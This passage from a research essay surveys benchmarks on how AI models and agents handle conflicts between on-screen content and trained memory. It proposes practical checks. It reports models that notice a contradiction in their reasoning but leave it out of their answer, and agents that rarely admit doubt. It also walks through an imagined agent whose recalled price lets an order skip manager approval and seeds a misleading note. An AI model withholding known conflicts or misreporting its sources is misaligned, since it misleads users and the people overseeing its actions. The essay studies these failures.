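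Models also seem to be bad at suspecting that their knowledge is out of date. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search on people who had died or left office after the models' knowledge ended. At high reasoning effort, the models nearly always answered correctly when asked directly if someone was alive. They did much worse when the death mattered but the request didn't mention it. One request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. Tony Hoare would have been an obvious choice, but he had died in March 2026. With the models' own search tools, accuracy on requests like this was a median of 27.5 points lower than on the direct questions. The drop was 15.0 points for people who had left office, perhaps because models expect officeholders to change. This is only indirect evidence about dashboards, where the model doesn't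 have to look for the new value because it is already on the screen.

The argument for correcting the page is that pages contain mistakes, and sometimes forgeries. A faithful reading doesn't help someone who copies 8,116 metres into a textbook. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards correction in one group of text-only tasks, where an agent has to correct a user's false claim before acting on it. In one task, the user asks for the import tariff on sushi and says that sushi comes from Korea. Most agents calculated the tariff for Korea. Across the 71 tasks in this group, the success rates of nine models ranged from 7.0% to 67.6%. The false claims come from a user rather than a document, so the situations differ. Still, a model that accepted everything it was given could do very well on CVLAT and would fail all 71 of these tasks.

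Neither policy can be right everywhere, because a disagreement means different things for different facts. Suppose that the page is wrong with probability e and the model's memory is wrong with probability m, that the two are independent, and that they never share the same error. When they disagree, the probability that the page is right is

m(1 − e) / (m + e − me).

A model should accept a surprising software price on a page but be suspicious of a surprising height for a famous mountain, because the model's memory of the price is much more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, the page has a 1% chance of error. If there is a 60% chance that the price has changed since training, the page is right in 98% of disagreements with the model. If there is only a 0.1% chance that the model has learned the wrong height, the page is right in 9% of them.

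In CVLAT, the altered values are false by design (e = 1). The test can show whether a model has the useful ability to follow a chart that contradicts its knowledge, but not whether the model can tell when it should follow the chart.

### Reporting the value and the conflict

A model can give both answers, for example by replying, "The chart shows K2 as taller, but Everest is the taller mountain, so someone may have swapped the values." This gives the user the displayed answer and a reason to check it. For the typing error, a similar reply would give 8,116 to a person who needs an exact copy and warn a person who needs the real height. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in AI agents, lists a similar remedy in which the agent gives its memory-based and source-based answers separately, as DisentQA's two-answer model did.

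A model that flagged every disagreement between the page and its own recall would raise false alarms. With the invented figures above, its warnings would point to a real error 91% of the time on mountain heights but 2% of the time on prices, and users of a price dashboard would soon ignore them. Warnings are most useful for facts that rarely change, or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

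Most tests don't allow this kind of reply. CVLAT's prompt asks for a single letter, so a model can choose K2 or Everest but can't add a comment. It can also choose "Omit", but that tells the user neither what the chart shows nor what is wrong with it. Yes/no questions don't allow a comment either. Researchers could add an option such as "K2 on this chart, but the chart is wrong", but that would hint at the problem. A fair test has to let the model answer in its own words and then check whether it raised the conflict without being prompted.

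### Benchmarks that score a warning

Some benchmarks score whether a model points out a contradiction. Wang and colleagues require this in ChartHal when a question contradicts the chart. In *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into web pages, slides, charts and posters and told models to find them. One product page, for example, names IKEA as the brand in one place and Lorell in another. OpenAI's o1 found 51.4% of the 534 errors when it answered in its own words, GPT-4o found 33.1%, and the four open models each found less than 18%.

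Some models report contradictions much more often when asked to look for them, but others do not. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used 272 of these altered pages to give models ordinary tasks that depended on the contradictory part. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the contradiction 25% of the time and GPT-4o 32%. When asked directly whether the page contained a contradiction, o3 said yes 75% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 29% of the time.

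Part of the problem is that models identify a contradiction in their reasoning and then omit it from their answer. Yan and colleagues also had the models write their reasoning and answer separately. On the contradictory pages, o3's reasoning mentioned the contradiction 35 percentage points more often than its answer did, and the gap for GPT-4o was 38 points. When the models had to ask a clarifying question instead of answering, both scored above 94% across all the types of flaw tested. But every test item had a flaw, so this result doesn't show how many needless questions the same rule would produce on ordinary pages.

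*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave agents text-based tasks, including research questions on which the underlying model was confident but wrong. Some tasks had no conflict, so the scoring could penalise false alarms. The paper scored whether the agent recognised a conflict while working, whether it followed up with a new tool call, and whether its final message admitted doubt when the answer was wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 90.0% for recognition on one set of search tasks. This is a good result, since an agent that flagged every task would score about 67% if half of them had a conflict.

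Agents often recognized a conflict but didn't tell the user. On another set of research questions, an agent running GPT-5 admitted doubt in only 1.6% of its wrong answers. Prompting it to name unresolved conflicts raised this rate to 60.7%, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The scores are somewhat noisy, since human annotators agreed on only 76% of the judgements about whether an agent had recognized a conflict.

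None of these benchmarks scores the reply about K2 and Everest. The contradictions in *MMIR* and *Hidden in Plain Sight* are within the page, so a model can find them without world knowledge. Sun and colleagues use no images. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) is closer in subject, and reports that most models favoured what they had learned and responded little to conflicting material. That finding shows which source models prefer, but not whether they would tell the user about the conflict.

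### How one recalled price can spread

An agent can act on a wrong answer before anyone sees it. Suppose that an agent buys software for an office of 200 people, and that any order above $5,000 a month needs a manager's approval:

1. The vendor's page shows a price of $30 per person. The model answers from memory and uses $20.
2. The agent calculates a monthly cost of $4,000, when the true cost is $6,000.
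3. Since $4,000 is below the limit, it places the order without asking for approval.
4. It writes in its notes: "Plan costs $20 per person. Order is within budget."
5. A month later, another agent reads the note and budgets $48,000 for the year instead of $72,000.

The second agent has done nothing wrong by the standard of these tests, because it followed its source. The $20 was a recalled value, but the second agent saw it displayed in the note, which doesn't show where it came from. A person who checked the notes against the budget would find that they agree.

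An old account status could spread in the same way. If the first agent remembers that a customer's account is active and overlooks the word "Suspended" on the screen, it may ship the goods and record the account as active.

### What tests of agents have found

None of the studies here alters a dashboard or web page to contradict something the model learned in training and then tracks how an agent acts on the altered content. There is evidence about some of the individual steps in this chain.

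*Read Before You Use* tests whether models use what they can read in stored screenshots. The researchers erased an important piece of text in a screenshot from an agent's memory and drew a plausible alternative in its place, such as changing the filename main_yolo.py to detect.py. They then asked both a "read probe", which is a direct question about the altered detail, and the original question, whose answer depends on that detail. They also made similar changes to memories stored as text. The table shows how often three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model gave answers that matched the altered memory.

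| Version of the model | Image: read probe | Image: original question | Text: read probe | Text: original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 88.7% | 48.7% | 88.5% | 40.0% |
| Trained to answer questions | 86.1% | 46.1% | 90.2% | 58.2% |
| Trained to read, then to answer | 87.8% | 57.4% | 91.1% | 59.6% |

All three versions of the model could usually read the new filename or other detail, but they used it in only about half of their answers to the original questions. The gap was just as large for text, so poor vision isn't the main cause. Training the model to read first raised its use of altered images by 11.3 points over training on answers alone, although both versions read the images about equally well.

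These failures don't necessarily mean that the model's prior knowledge overrode what it was shown. Nothing in its training gives the model a reason to expect main_yolo.py over detect.py, and many of the original questions are hard anyway. Even with unaltered memories and evidence selected by people, the untrained version answered only 62.9% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so 48.7% is less alarming than it looks. There were also only 115 altered images, compared with 732 altered texts.

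*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that operate websites and apps. Such a model often receives a screenshot together with the page's structure, a text description of its buttons, labels and values. The researchers changed one value in the structure and left the screenshot alone. In one example, a button reads "Reservations" in the screenshot and "Budget Truck" in the structure. They also collected 225 natural mismatches from 38 live websites. Some arose because a clock, counter or price ticker changed after the structure was captured but before the screenshot was taken, so the value in the structure was outdated.

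| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Followed the edited structure after reading the screenshot correctly | Followed an outdated value from a live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 30% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 71% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 75% | 88% |

The models could read the screen but still reported the other value, as in an override. People given both sources followed the false structure only 3% of the time. The figures for outdated values are rough because they come from 42 cases on 11 sites.

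The wrong value also led to wrong actions. In tasks of up to six clicks, Zhang and colleagues introduced a mismatch only at the first step. Without the mismatch, three models had succeeded in 77–86% of these tasks. When a task needed at least two steps and a model followed the false structure at the first one, it ended up on the wrong page and recovered at most 3% of the time, even though the later screens were accurate.

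This is good evidence that agents recover badly from an early mistake, at least in simple clicking tasks. It is weaker evidence about recall, because the competing value was in the input, not in the model's memory. The way agents clicked also mattered, since two agents that gave screen coordinates followed the false structure in only 2–7% of cases, while agents that picked an element from the text list nearly always followed it.

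Lyu and colleagues ran a test closer to the account example, again in text. They gave an agent both an old and a current record for a contact, and the agent had to avoid acting on the old one. After human checks, success rates ranged from 23.0% to 79.7%.

### Checks for a real page

Anyone who plans to use an agent on a particular dashboard can borrow the controls from the research. They can ask for the price several times without the page, then again with a copy of the page on which the vendor and product are called "Vendor A" and "Plan B". Compared with the answer for the real page, these runs narrow down the cause of an error:

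| Without the page | Anonymised page | Real page | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | $30 | The model reads the price and uses it |
| $20 | $30 | $20 | Override |
| $20 | Wrong or no answer | $20 | Misreading, followed by an answer from memory |
| No consistent answer | Wrong | Wrong | Misreading |

The anonymised copy has to cover the page's structure as well as the screenshot, because the hidden text could still contain an old price or a familiar name.

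Tests should compare an agent's answers as well as its overall success. *CogArena* (2026) removed the screenshots from four tasks, and scores fell by 31–53% on all of them. Two of those tasks presented their content as text, so the agents probably needed the screenshots partly to navigate the page. A drop in success without the screen therefore doesn't prove that an agent was reading the figures on it. The agent's log of actions doesn't prove this either, because *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) describes agents that run several searches and then answer from memory.

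Where the underlying data are available, an ordinary program can check the price the agent reports against the database. This catches both misreading and override, and it can also expose a faulty chart. In *VisAudit* (2026), each altered chart comes with a truthful data table and summary, and an agent has to find the flaw and repair it. The data need to come from the same moment as the screen, or the program may compare a new price with an old one. The check also can't catch a typing error or forged figure already in the database, so important values need a second, independent source.

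The agent's notes should include where and when it read each value, and any remembered value that disagreed. For example, a note could read "$30 per person, from the vendor's pricing page on 5 December; differs from a remembered $20". A later agent or a person can then check the value against the page.
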